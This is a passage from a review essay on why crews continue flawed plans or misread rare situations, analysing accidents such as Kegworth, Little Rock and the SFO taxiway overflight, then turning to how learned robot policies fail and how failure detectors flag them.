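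Some tactical decision errors are not continuations. The most common kind, accounting for 26 of the 51 errors, was a captain's failure to act while flying the aircraft. In 16 of these 26, which occurred in ten accidents, the captain failed to go around (abandon the landing and climb away).

Orasanu, Fischer and Davison (2002), in *Risk Perception*, report that about three-quarters of the 51 tactical decision errors, or about 38, were plan continuation errors. They take the figure from a 2001 chapter that Orasanu and Davison wrote with Martin. The share of accidents involving such an error must be lower, because only 25 of the 37 accidents (68%) involved any tactical decision error.

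*Pressing the Approach*, a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation by Benjamin Berman, an airline pilot, and Key Dismukes, a NASA scientist, gives two more figures. In a NASA study of 19 airline accidents, they and a colleague found signs of plan continuation in at least nine. They also cite a Foundation task force that found "press-on-itis", the pilots' word for plan continuation, in 42% of the accidents and incidents it reviewed. The task force studied accidents during approach and landing and cases of aircraft flown into the ground. Its figure would probably be lower for accidents of every kind, because crews have to decide whether to continue more often on approach than in cruise.

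| Figure | What it is a share of | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 37 | Airline accidents involving the crew, counting those with any tactical decision error | NTSB |
| About three-quarters | Tactical decision errors in those accidents, counting continuations | Orasanu and colleagues |
| At least 9 of 19 | Airline accidents in the NASA study | Berman and Dismukes |
| 42% | Accidents and incidents that the task force reviewed | Berman and Dismukes |
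| 62% | Bad-weather accidents in private and charter flying | Orasanu and colleagues |
| 35% | Incident reports about weather decisions by private and charter pilots | Orasanu and colleagues |

All these figures come from flights that had gone wrong or at least worried someone, so they don't measure how likely a crew is to stick to a bad plan. They also combine crews who missed the change with crews who noticed it. In about two-thirds of the incident reports that described a continuation, the pilots said they should have acted differently, but that does not show what they understood at the time.

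### Four proposed causes

Orasanu and Martin propose four causes, based on the NTSB's accidents. One is ambiguous cues. Weather often gets worse gradually, and no single moment separates a safe approach from a dangerous one. Crews are already set on going ahead and need a good deal of evidence to change plans. They may also have to justify a diversion that costs the airline money, which is harder when the evidence is unclear. A crew can therefore miss the change, or suspect it but have a reason to wait.

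Crews may also underestimate the risk. They know that a storm is there but judge it manageable. People tend to take more risks when every option looks like a loss, and Orasanu and Martin ask, but do not answer, whether diverting feels like a loss to pilots.

The third cause is a conflict between goals. Airlines want flights to arrive on time and use little fuel, and pilots care what other pilots think of them. Orasanu and colleagues asked pilots at a large American airline what came to mind when they thought about risk, and 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the same pilots said that risks to schedules, costs and careers came up more often in their decisions. In the accidents the NTSB studied, 17 of the 31 flights with a known schedule were running late. That suggests pressure to land, though the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to how often ordinary flights run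 late.

Finally, crews may fail to think through where the plan is leading. Time pressure and stress make it harder to imagine the next few minutes or keep several possibilities in mind, and people fall back on their most familiar responses.

Of the four factors, only ambiguity leads directly to misrecognition. A crew that understands the weather correctly can still underestimate a risk, put the schedule first or fail to look ahead.

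### A thunderstorm at Little Rock

Berman and Dismukes examine two accidents. In the first, on 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 was approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, at an hour when its pilots were usually asleep. They had been awake for more than 16 hours.

The pilots knew from the start that thunderstorms might affect the landing. Before beginning the approach, they saw lightning and rain near the airport, and their weather radar showed a storm to the northwest. They could not know whether they could land before the storm arrived, so it was reasonable to continue at this stage.

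Over the next few minutes, air traffic control reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility. The crew kept adjusting the plan without giving it up. They accepted a different runway to suit the wind, tried a short visual approach to land sooner, and then switched to an instrument approach as conditions got worse.

Someone who reads those radio messages together can easily infer that the storm had reached the airport, but the pilots heard them one at a time while flying. For several minutes their radar pointed away from the storm because controllers were turning them towards the runway, and it could not have shown the winds spreading out from the storm anyway. Berman and Dismukes think the pilots may still have expected the storm to be some way off, which would have made them less sensitive to signs that it had arrived. If so, they had read the situation correctly at first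 but misrecognised it after it changed.

Continuing also gave them more to do. The first officer later recalled "how fast and compressed everything seemed to happen" as they turned towards the runway. They forgot to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that rise after touchdown and help the aircraft brake. They also did not finish the landing checklist, which would have reminded them to do so.

Seconds before landing, rain hid the runway. The captain said, "I can't see it," but then it reappeared. Below 200 feet he struggled with crosswinds, and an automatic system warned twice that the aircraft was sinking too fast. The first officer thought about telling him to go around, but if he did, he spoke too softly to be heard. The aircraft braked poorly, ran off the side of the runway at high speed and hit the approach light supports at the far end. The crash killed 11 people, including the captain.

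By the end, the two pilots may have been making different errors. The first officer had seen enough to consider stopping, so misreading the situation can't fully explain why he let the landing go on. The captain may have thought he could still manage the landing, or he may have known he couldn't and seen no better option.

### Too high and too fast at Burbank

On 5 March 2000, controllers brought Southwest Airlines Flight 1455, a Boeing 737, in high and fast toward Burbank, California. There was no storm, but a tailwind aloft made it harder for the plane to slow down. Just after 18:04 the approach controller told the crew to keep their speed at 230 knots or more. At 18:08:21 they received clearance for a visual approach, and 92 seconds later the tower cleared them to land.

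The airline's procedures called for a stable approach by 1,000 feet, with speed, path and rate of descent all within limits. At that height the aircraft was far above the normal path, more than 50 knots too fast, and descending at over three times the proper rate. It was flying too fast for the captain to extend the flaps fully. An automatic voice repeated "SINK RATE" and "PULL UP". Berman and Dismukes give a descent rate of 2,624 feet a minute. At that rate, the aircraft would descend the last 1,000 feet in about 23 seconds.

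The aircraft touched down near the usual point at 182 knots, more than 40 above the target. It crashed through a fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a service station. Two passengers suffered serious injuries.

The pilots could see that they were high and fast, but they could not see directly whether they would lose the extra height and speed in time, because no airliner has a display that projects its energy to the point where it will stop. They had to estimate this from the slope to the runway, the airspeed and the thrust, as well as drag and braking, which no instrument showed. Another aircraft was slow to clear the runway ahead and took some of their attention. The runway was also much shorter than those they were used to, and Berman and Dismukes think the workload made them less likely to remember this.

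Flying the aircraft may slow a captain's decisions. The NTSB describes a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when the first officer was.

The captain said afterwards that he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast. He may have mistaken the approach for a familiar kind that starts steep and settles down in time, which would be misrecognition. But he could have said the same if he had simply misread his speed or overrated his skill. The first officer's case is clearer because he saw that the approach was outside the limits. He kept quiet because the captain was already trying everything to bring it back within them.

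Silence like his was common in the accidents the NTSB reviewed. Crew members failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error in 31 of the 37, and nobody challenged 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors. The NTSB suggests that a failure to act is particularly hard to challenge because there is no clear moment to speak up. The first officer can always wait a few more seconds, hoping the captain will act.

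### How safe landings change a pilot's sense of risk

Berman and Dismukes believe that almost any experienced pilot in these crews' position, knowing only what they knew, would have been vulnerable to similar errors. They think experience is partly responsible. A pilot who continues a poor approach usually lands safely. As the safe landings add up, he unconsciously lowers his estimate of the danger and begins to take greater chances. His colleagues do the same, and soon the airline's pilots commonly fly outside its written limits.

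A pilot's own record is a poor guide to a rare danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that continuing a bad approach ends in a crash once in 1,000 times. A captain who does this 50 times has a 95% chance of landing safely every time. If the rate were one in 100,000, his chance would be 99.95%. Fifty safe landings therefore barely help him tell the two rates apart, although one is a hundred times the other. They may still feel like strong evidence that he can handle such approaches.

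The problem is worse because going around always means a small loss of time, fuel and convenience, while continuing brings only a tiny chance of disaster. Berman and Dismukes note that people generally prefer a very small risk of a severe loss to a small loss that is certain.

This lowered sense of risk mostly affects pilots who have noticed the problem. The captain sees that he is flying too fast but no longer thinks it matters much. It could also lead him to misrecognize the situation, if he has heard the same warning before so many safe landings that he takes it as part of a normal approach. Berman and Dismukes infer this whole process from accidents and from what pilots commonly do, and did not measure it by following pilots through their careers.

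### Does experience make pilots press on?

If past success makes pilots bolder, experienced pilots should continue into danger more often, unless they are also better at recognizing danger. Most experiments on this have studied private pilots who fly by sight, under visual flight rules, and encounter weather too poor for it.

Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, put 32 pilots from a university training programme through a simulated solo flight of about an hour. None of them was qualified to fly by instruments. After about 45 minutes, visibility dropped from five miles to two and the cloud base from 5,000 feet to 1,500, putting conditions below the legal minimum for visual flight. The pilots then had five minutes to decide whether to divert, and 22 of the 32 carried on.

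Pilots who continued overestimated the visibility by 1.4 nautical miles on average, while the errors of those who diverted averaged out to zero. Those who continued also rated their own skill higher, at 4.6 on a seven-point scale against 4.3. Visibility estimates, skill ratings and reported frequency of risk-taking together predicted 87% of the decisions. Guessing that every pilot would continue would have been right 69% of the time. The visibility estimates contributed most to the prediction, which suggests that many pilots carried on because they didn't realise how bad the weather was.

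The evidence is not conclusive, because the pilots gave their estimates after making their decisions, and someone who had just flown into cloud might remember the view as better than it was. Pilots who diverted overestimated the height of the cloud by about as much as those who continued, so misjudging the weather did not always lead to continuing. The two groups had similar flying hours, but the most experienced pilot had only 259, so the study provides little evidence about experts.

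Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002), in *The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions*, varied whether pilots met bad weather early or late in a flight. Pilots who met it early flew longer before diverting and were more optimistic about the conditions. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots pressed on because they had already invested time and effort. More experienced pilots turned back sooner, in both time and distance, which counts against the idea that past success makes pilots reckless. The researchers suggest that poor assessment of the situation and inexperience explain at least part of why pilots continue into bad weather.

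More recent work suggests the opposite. *Effects of distance flown on pilot decision making in continued flight* (2024) describes an experiment in which 36 licensed pilots each flew two simulated flights, one along a coast in worsening weather and one over mountains with cloud forming below. They broke visual flight rules in 42% of the flights. In the coastal flight, pilots who had flown further were more likely to continue. Those who continued saw the risks differently and tolerated more risk than those who stopped, and they tended to be more active pilots with better qualifications.

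The two results about experience may be compatible. The 2002 experiment measured how far pilots went before turning back, and the later one recorded whether they continued. Better-qualified pilots might accept more bad weather at first and still notice sooner when it became too much. Total experience also differs from qualifications or recent activity. Well-qualified pilots may also have better reason to think they can get through. Neither experiment supports a simple rule that experience protects or endangers pilots.

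Researchers who analysed 276 reports that pilots had filed with a national incident-reporting system after encountering weather also linked plan continuation to flying hours, as well as to poor visibility and conflict within the crew. But private, charter and airline pilots differed in how often they continued, and different factors mattered in each group. Airline pilots usually have far more hours than private pilots, so the overall link with hours could partly reflect the kind of flying pilots do.

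In *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, Rosser (2025) examines how a pilot's attitudes affect these decisions. Attitudes would mainly explain why someone continues after seeing the danger, as the risk-tolerant pilots in the 2024 experiment seem to have done. They are a less natural explanation for the students who overestimated how far they could see.

### How often crews continue and land safely

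Records of ordinary flights partly support the objection that "plan continuation" is only hindsight. Investigators apply the term when they already know that the flight crashed. If most crews continue in the same conditions and land without trouble, the crews that crashed may have been unlucky rather than biased.

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, tracked arrivals at Dallas–Fort Worth on nine stormy days. In nearly 2,000 encounters with storms, about two-thirds of the aircraft flew through the storm and a third went around it. Within 20 to 30 kilometres of the airport, almost all flew through, including some in heavier rain than controllers expected pilots to accept. Aircraft were more likely to fly through when they were following another aircraft, running more than 15 minutes late, or flying after dark. The pilots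 of Flight 1420 may have acted much as other crews do when they meet a storm near an airport.

Unstable approaches show the same pattern. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around on only about 3% of those. In *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013) started from the same figure and asked why pilots do not go around on the other 97%. Their work was part of the same project, so it is not independent confirmation.

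In 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable. Crews would go around on about 120 and continue the other 3,880, and nearly all of those would end in a safe landing.

Continuing an unstable approach can still be much more dangerous than flying a stable one. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reports that 48% of runway excursions (aircraft running off the side or end of a runway) follow unstable approaches. If that share applied to the 100,000 approaches, the 3,880 continued unstable ones would produce nearly half the excursions and the 96,000 stable ones the rest, so a landing from an unstable approach would be about 23 times as likely to end in an excursion as one from a stable approach. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods and sets of flights. Bad weather also causes both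 unstable approaches and excursions, so continuing does not explain the whole difference.

Going around is also risky. ICAO points out that pilots are more likely to lose control of the aircraft during a go-around than in other phases of flight. An excursion rate alone therefore can't show that a captain who continued should have gone around.

The objection is weaker when someone sets the standard before the flight. The Burbank approach was outside the airline's limits at 1,000 feet, and would have been even if the aircraft had stopped in time. In the simulator, Wiegmann and Goh decided in advance when the weather would fall below the legal minimum. Both cases are plan continuation regardless of the outcome. Little Rock is harder to judge because the storm's position and winds were uncertain throughout.

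In another study, the NTSB compared weather accidents in private flying with 135 flights that had no accident, and interviewed the pilots of those 135 flights. It found several features of pilots and flights that were associated with a higher risk of an accident. Such a comparison can show which flights are more dangerous, but not whether the pilots in the accidents had noticed the weather changing.

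FlightGlobal reports that in the Flight Safety Foundation's project, crews who continued an unstable approach scored lower on all nine measures of situational awareness (how well pilots keep track of what is happening) than crews who went around. They had also talked much less about possible threats. This fits the idea that many of them did not fully see the problem. But a crew that has decided to land anyway has little reason to discuss threats, so the lack of discussion could be a result of that decision as well as a cause.

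## Accidents in which a rare event was taken for a common one

The pilots at Little Rock and Burbank started with a reasonable plan and kept to it too long. In other accidents, the crew misread the problem almost as soon as it began. Investigators of these accidents can study experienced people doing their own jobs, often with recorders running. They can establish what the crew noticed, which familiar pattern it fitted, which available cue could have told the two situations apart, what seemed to confirm the mistake, and when someone corrected it.

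### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing through 28,300 feet on its way from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The pilots felt heavy shaking and smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally, and the left one failed as they came in to land. The aircraft crashed into a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) gives the findings of the official British investigation, which Trimble led.

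There was no fire warning or other alarm when the shaking began. The commander looked at the engine instruments but later said they had given him no clear indication. When he asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer said, "It's the le ... it's the right one." The commander told him to throttle it back, only 19 seconds after the shaking started. The first officer closed the throttle of the engine he had named, so he had not simply reached for the wrong lever. He could not remember afterwards what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that he found them hard to interpret, or that he looked during a six-second lull when the left engine was running fairly steadily.

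The familiar pattern was an engine failure with a fire. Pilots practise for this in the simulator, where almost every engine problem ends in a shutdown. Neither pilot had experienced this combination of noise, shaking and a burning smell without a fire warning.

The left engine's vibration gauge gave the cue that distinguished the rare event from the common one. It reached the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed. Its lit pointer was small and, at its maximum, stood close to more prominent digits in the same colour.

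The commander later said he had thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin and had believed, from his knowledge of other aircraft, that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. Suspecting the right engine might have been reasonable on other types he had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin's air comes from the left engine. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence, although it looks like a clear example of misapplied experience. The pilots had noticed the fumes in the cockpit, and the commander did not ask about smoke in the cabin until after the shutdown. Trimble thinks it more likely that he accepted the first officer's answer, believing that the first officer had seen something definite.

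The vibration gauge is a better example of how older aircraft may have misled the commander. Vibration gauges on earlier jets performed poorly, and many pilots had come to dismiss them. The commander had flown one of these jets, the DC-9, and his 737 training did not point out how much the gauges had improved. He may have learned to ignore the one instrument that could have shown him his mistake. But the first officer also missed the gauge, and he had flown jet airliners for only six months, too short a time to have formed the same habit. The gauge's small pointer and the gap in both pilots' training probably mattered as well.

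### When a coincidence looks like confirmation

Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) use an air crash to describe how a coincidence can mislead someone about a system. In that accident, the plane's shuddering stopped within a second or two of the first officer closing the right throttle. When two events happen one after the other, as a person expects, she can conclude that the first caused the second and become more confident that she understands the system, even when the events occurred together for another reason.

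At Kegworth, the other reason was probably the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically. The damaged left engine had been surging because it could no longer sustain the power set for it. The crew disconnected the autothrottle just before closing the right throttle, and Trimble thinks this let the left engine recover. So the pilots had probably stopped the shuddering, but they were wrong about which of their actions had done it.

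Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilots thought it 60% likely that the right engine was at fault. They gave closing its throttle a 90% chance of stopping the shuddering if they were right and a 2% chance if they were wrong. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should have risen to 98.5% when the shuddering stopped. If they had known that disconnecting the autothrottle could also quieten the left engine, they might have raised the 2% to 50%, and their confidence would have risen only to 73%. They could have reasoned correctly throughout and still reached the wrong conclusion, because they didn't know how the damaged system behaved.

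Throttling back one engine was a sensible test. If the shuddering had continued, Trimble says, the commander would have tried each engine in turn. But to complete the test, the pilots would have had to open the right throttle again and see whether the shuddering came back. It probably would not have, since the left engine ran fairly steadily for the next minute, and that would have given them a reason to doubt their diagnosis.

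Other signs supported the pilots' decision. The smell cleared after they shut down the right engine, and the left one seemed to run normally at reduced power. It was still vibrating badly, and many passengers could feel it, but the pilots apparently no longer noticed. Passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. Many of those passengers were puzzled when the commander announced that he had shut down the right one, but none told the cabin crew. The three attendants later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

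About seven minutes after the shaking began, the commander started to review what had happened. He said, "Now what indications did we actually get," but radio messages interrupted him and he did not return to the question. The left engine lost power nearly 19 minutes after the blade broke. The commander only then told the first officer to restart the other engine, when they had less than a minute left. Trimble writes that only an exceptional crew would have questioned the link between their action and its apparent result.

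### A high water level at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, thought the reactor's cooling system had too much water when it was actually leaking. A relief valve had opened to release excess pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated the accident.

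The operators watched the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Normally, a high level in the tank means the circuit has plenty of water. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because the steam cushion keeps the pressure under control. When emergency pumps started and the level kept rising, they concluded that the pumps were adding too much water. They cut the flow sharply within a few minutes.

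The level was rising because of the leak. The valve at the top of the pressuriser was stuck open, so the pressure in the whole circuit fell. Water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser.

The falling pressure, which the operators could read on their panel, was the sign that the pumps were not overfilling the circuit. Overfilling should have made the pressure rise along with the level.

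Two other signs seemed to rule out a new leak through the valve. A light on the panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the electrical signal to open the valve had stopped. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, which pointed to the new fault, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the operators put the heat down to that familiar, harmless leak.

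At 6:22, a newly arrived supervisor had the operators close a backup valve, which stopped the leak. They took longer to grasp how much water the reactor had lost.

The operators mistook the situation for a familiar one, but this is weak evidence that long experience was to blame. They were following a rule from their training, which a new operator from the same course would also have learned. Similarly, some of the medical students and trainees who misread the missing heart-valve click were applying an error from their textbook.

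### A taxiway taken for a runway

Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, the pilots of Air Canada Flight 759, coming in to land at San Francisco with 140 people on board, lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. They flew over the first at 100 feet and descended to about 60 feet over the second before climbing. According to the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), they passed 10 to 20 feet above the second airliner.

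The pilots expected to see two lit runways side by side, 28 Left and 28 Right, and to land on 28 Right. But the airport had closed 28 Left for construction at 11 p.m. and switched off its lights soon afterwards. The captain had flown to San Francisco many times and had never seen that runway dark. The first officer had landed at the airport two nights earlier, shortly before the runway closed. The captain therefore took the only lit runway for 28 Left and the taxiway beside it for 28 Right.

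The pilots received notice of the closure twice, on page 8 of a 27-page package before the flight and in a message during the flight. Neither pilot remembered it when they needed to.

From the air, the taxiway looked something like a runway. Two of the waiting airliners had wingspans about equal to the runway's width, so their wingtip lights partly resembled runway edge lights. Their flashing red beacons resembled approach lights. The real runway was also lit, and it was where the pilots expected to see 28 Left.

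Several visible cues distinguished the taxiway from the runway. A taxiway has green lights along its centre, whereas a runway's are white, and this taxiway also had flashing yellow lights that warn taxiing pilots not to enter the runway. The pilots later recalled seeing the green lights, but the sight did not change their minds. The Kegworth pilots, by contrast, had perhaps failed to look. The captain also noticed lights across the surface ahead, probably the yellow ones. He thought they belonged to an aircraft on the runway, so he still took the surface for the runway.

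The aircraft lined up with the taxiway at 11:54:28. At 11:55:45, the first officer told the tower that he could see lights on the runway and asked whether they were still cleared to land. Seven seconds later, the controller replied that nobody else was on runway 28 Right. This was true and could have reassured them, but the pilots could still see the lights, and the first officer began to think that something was wrong. Thirteen seconds after the controller's reply, the captain opened the throttles at a height of 89 feet. The first officer said that he called for a go-around at the same moment. The controller ordered one four seconds later.

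A radio beam could also have guided the pilots, but they had to tune its frequency by hand, which no other approach in the airline's Airbus A320 database required. The first officer missed this step and the captain did not notice. The first officer was also looking down at his charts and settings while the captain lined up with the taxiway, so for over a minute only the captain was judging the view outside.

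San Francisco is unusual among these cases because other crews faced nearly the same scene. Between the closure of 28 Left and Flight 759's approach, nine aircraft flew the same procedure and landed safely on 28 Right. The last was a Delta flight about four minutes ahead of Flight 759. Its crew knew that 28 Left had closed but still weren't sure where they were. The first officer initially thought that they might be lined up with 28 Left and that the taxiway might be 28 Right. They checked their course on the navigation display, and at about 300 feet they could read the number painted on the runway.

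The Delta crew's doubt suggests that many pilots could have mistaken the taxiway for the runway. The crew knew about the closure but were still confused, and an independent check resolved their confusion. The Air Canada captain had about 20,000 flying hours, but we can't attribute his error to experience, because he had also been awake for more than 19 hours and had no radio beam to guide him. The NTSB lists fatigue and the untuned frequency among the contributing factors. It does not compare his experience with that of the nine crews who landed correctly.

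### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, the first of them in Indonesia, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly moved the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had probably never heard of it.

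Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault by its likeness to a runaway stabiliser, a known problem in which the stabiliser moves when nobody has commanded it, and would respond in the same way. The standard response is to cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, and this would have been the right response to the new fault too.

The MCAS failure did not closely resemble a runaway stabiliser. A runaway typically continues until someone stops it, but MCAS ran for several seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, and started again a few seconds after the pilot released the switch. On a 737, the wheel that shows the stabiliser moving also turns by itself in normal flight, so its movement did not stand out. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. In a 2019 report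 on Boeing's safety assessment, the NTSB found that the company's simulator tests had not included these warnings and alerts.

The captain of Flight 610 trimmed against the system more than 20 times while the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The airspeed was unreliable, so they had recognised part of the problem. But Indonesian investigators found no sign that the crew had identified a runaway stabiliser, and nothing suggests that they had settled on another familiar explanation for the nose-down movements. The accident is therefore closer to failing to recognise a situation than to mistaking it for a familiar one, as with the fire chiefs at the burning pumping station, who had nothing to compare their fire with.

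The previous night, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and reached Jakarta safely. They mistook the fault for a familiar one if "runaway stabiliser" means a broken motor or switch, but they were right if it means any movement that nobody commanded. The broader definition is more useful to someone who has to act within seconds, because every case it covers calls for the same first step.

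By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the fault. The first officer of Flight 302, who had only 361 flying hours, called for the switches that cut the motor's power, and the crew used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. Power to the motor later returned, apparently because the crew restored it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots had recognised the fault well enough to choose the prescribed response, but they still died in the crash.

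Boeing's design relied on a wrong assumption about how pilots would classify a fault. This is much better established than misrecognition by the crew, which is not clear in either accident. Boeing could have tested the assumption by presenting pilots with the fault and all its alarms and watching what they did.

### What accident reports can show about experience

In the three clearer cases, a sign against the wrong reading was available well before anyone corrected it.

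| Case | Wrong reading | Visible sign against it | How long it lasted | What came just before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kegworth | The right engine was failing | Left engine's vibration gauge at its maximum | Nearly 19 minutes | The left engine lost power |
| Three Mile Island | The circuit had too much water | Pressure fell while the level rose | More than two hours | A supervisor arrived |
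| San Francisco | The taxiway was the runway | Green centre lights | About a minute and a half | The controller said the runway was clear |

As far as the evidence shows, none of the three crews found the error by rechecking the cue that could have revealed it; something new had to happen first. Accident files would look like this even if most people rechecked their first judgment on their own, so these cases can't show that people rarely do. If the Kegworth crew had looked at the gauge again after 30 seconds, while the right engine was still running, they could have opened its throttle and landed safely, and the flight would not be in the accident files.

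The same error can end harmlessly, so a study of only damaged reactors would miss some cases. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps while the water level rose. Their reactor was running at low power, they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the core was not damaged.

Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, notes that data on misreadings of a system's state are hard to gather because the misreadings are infrequent and cannot be observed directly. He used NASA's database of incident reports, in which pilots describe their own errors and near misses. The reports include misreadings that did no damage, but they leave out pilots who never realised they had misread anything, and they don't show how many pilots read the same situation correctly.

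Hindsight makes the cue that distinguished the rare event from the common one look more obvious than it was. Investigators of the Kegworth crash knew that the vibration gauge showed which engine was failing, but the pilots had a whole panel of instruments to read and an aircraft to fly. At San Francisco, the green taxiway lights were among hundreds of others. We know that someone could have used a visible cue, but not that most people would have.

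Investigators also depend on memories that may be wrong. The San Francisco captain thought he had begun to climb at about 400 feet, more than four times the true height. He also gave different accounts of the runway closure notice. A week after the incident, he said he had seen it before the flight. About a month after the incident, he said he and the first officer had discussed it but given it little weight because they expected to land before the runway closed. The cockpit voice recording could have shown what they said on the approach, but the recorder had overwritten it before the airline's senior officials learned how serious the incident was.

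The theories of their time partly determine what investigators look for. In 1970, a DC-9 crashed near Huntington, West Virginia, killing all 75 people on board. The voice recorder had picked up the pilots discussing the weather and visibility, yet the investigators did not examine their decision to keep descending. In 2003, a fishing boat capsized off Oregon, killing the captain and ten passengers. There was no recording, but by then Klein and others had published their work on expert decisions. The investigators cited Klein and examined at length why the captain had tried to cross a dangerous stretch of water. When investigators who know this work conclude that someone relied on experience, their conclusion is not fully independent evidence for the theory that people do so.

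The reports on Kegworth and San Francisco show that qualified pilots can misread a situation even when a cue that distinguishes it from the familiar one is in view. Data recorders also timed the pilots' actions to the second, which interviews can't do. But these records can't show how often such errors occur. They also can't show whether experience makes the errors more likely, because they include no novices who faced the same events.

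Comparing the two pilots in one cockpit does not fill that gap. At Kegworth, the first officer, with 3,290 flying hours, named the wrong engine, and the commander, with 13,176, accepted his answer. On the Ethiopian flight, the far less experienced pilot called for the right switches. In both cockpits the pilots shared information and divided the work, so neither judged independently.

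## How learned robot policies fail and what operators have been seen to do

Researchers have described how learned robot policies fail in far more detail than how operators interpret those failures. Most of the descriptions come from work on failure detectors, programs that raise an alarm while the robot is still working. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) defines a detector as a rule that takes the robot's observations and movements so far and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, it might return 1 after a gripper misses the object it should pick up. The alarm doesn't give a cause, so the operator still has to work out what went wrong.

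### What a failing policy looks like

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which follow a written instruction and plan a short sequence of movements at a time. The robot carries out the first few movements, and the model then plans again from new images. Successive plans therefore overlap in time, and in a successful run they mostly send the gripper to the same places.

In an unfamiliar scene, a robot policy's successive plans often contradict each other, and the arm moves erratically. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built a detector that measures how much these plans differ. It averages the difference over time because a policy sometimes changes its plan in successful runs too.

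Other failing policies stall. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition on simulated household tasks. One of its most common failures was to miss an object and close the gripper on air. The robot then stayed where it was, because the training data contained almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper for the policy to imitate.

A policy can also keep repeating a failed attempt. Engineers usually train policies on successful demonstrations, which show little about what to do after a miss. *CCDP* (2025) gives the example of a robot searching for a switch. Each failed attempt shows only where the switch is not, and a policy that doesn't use this information may search the same places again. The method in *CCDP* steers the robot towards other movements from the demonstrations, including infrequent ones.

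A failure is probably hardest to notice when the robot moves smoothly towards the wrong result. In one case from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot failed to grasp a black bowl but kept moving its empty gripper towards the plate where the bowl belonged. In another, a robot told to open a drawer made a placing movement near a plate.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a separate monitor for failures of this kind, because a check for erratic movement can miss them. The monitor is a model that takes as input the video, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The times are included because a slow robot that is making progress can look much like one that is failing. The paper treats these failures as less urgent than erratic ones. That is reasonable when a robot moves to a plate without the object it was meant to carry, but less so when it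 loads the wrong parcel onto a lorry that is about to leave.

Each form of failure could pass for something an operator already knows.

| What the operator sees | What it could be mistaken for | Discriminating cue |
|---|---|---|
| Jerky movement that keeps changing direction | A worn joint or a loose cable | The commands themselves jump about, whereas a worn arm fails to follow smooth commands |
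| An arm halted with its gripper closed | A jam | The gripper has closed fully on nothing, and the force reading is near zero |
| The same grasp again and again | A slippery parcel that needs another try | The parcel doesn't move at all between attempts |
| Smooth movement to the wrong place | A normal run, or a mistake in the order | The gripper is empty, or its contents don't match the instruction |

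The papers describe the failures, but the pairings in the table are illustrations. An experimenter would have to check that operators confuse each pair. Some cues are also easier to see than others. A camera may show an empty gripper, but comparing commands with movements requires a plot that many operators won't have on their screens.

*FoRe* (2026), a method for recovering from failed grasps, gives some support for using the force reading. It treats a rapid drop in force, followed by fluctuations near zero, as the sign of a failure. Such a reading suggests that the gripper is empty, but it doesn't show why the grasp missed. Glossy wrapping and a camera knocked out of place could both produce the same reading, and they need different repairs.

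Software can sometimes detect signs that no operator could see. A second detector by Seligmann and colleagues compares the model's internal state with its states on the training data, and can raise an alarm while the arm's movements still look smooth to a person watching.

### When an update makes experience out of date

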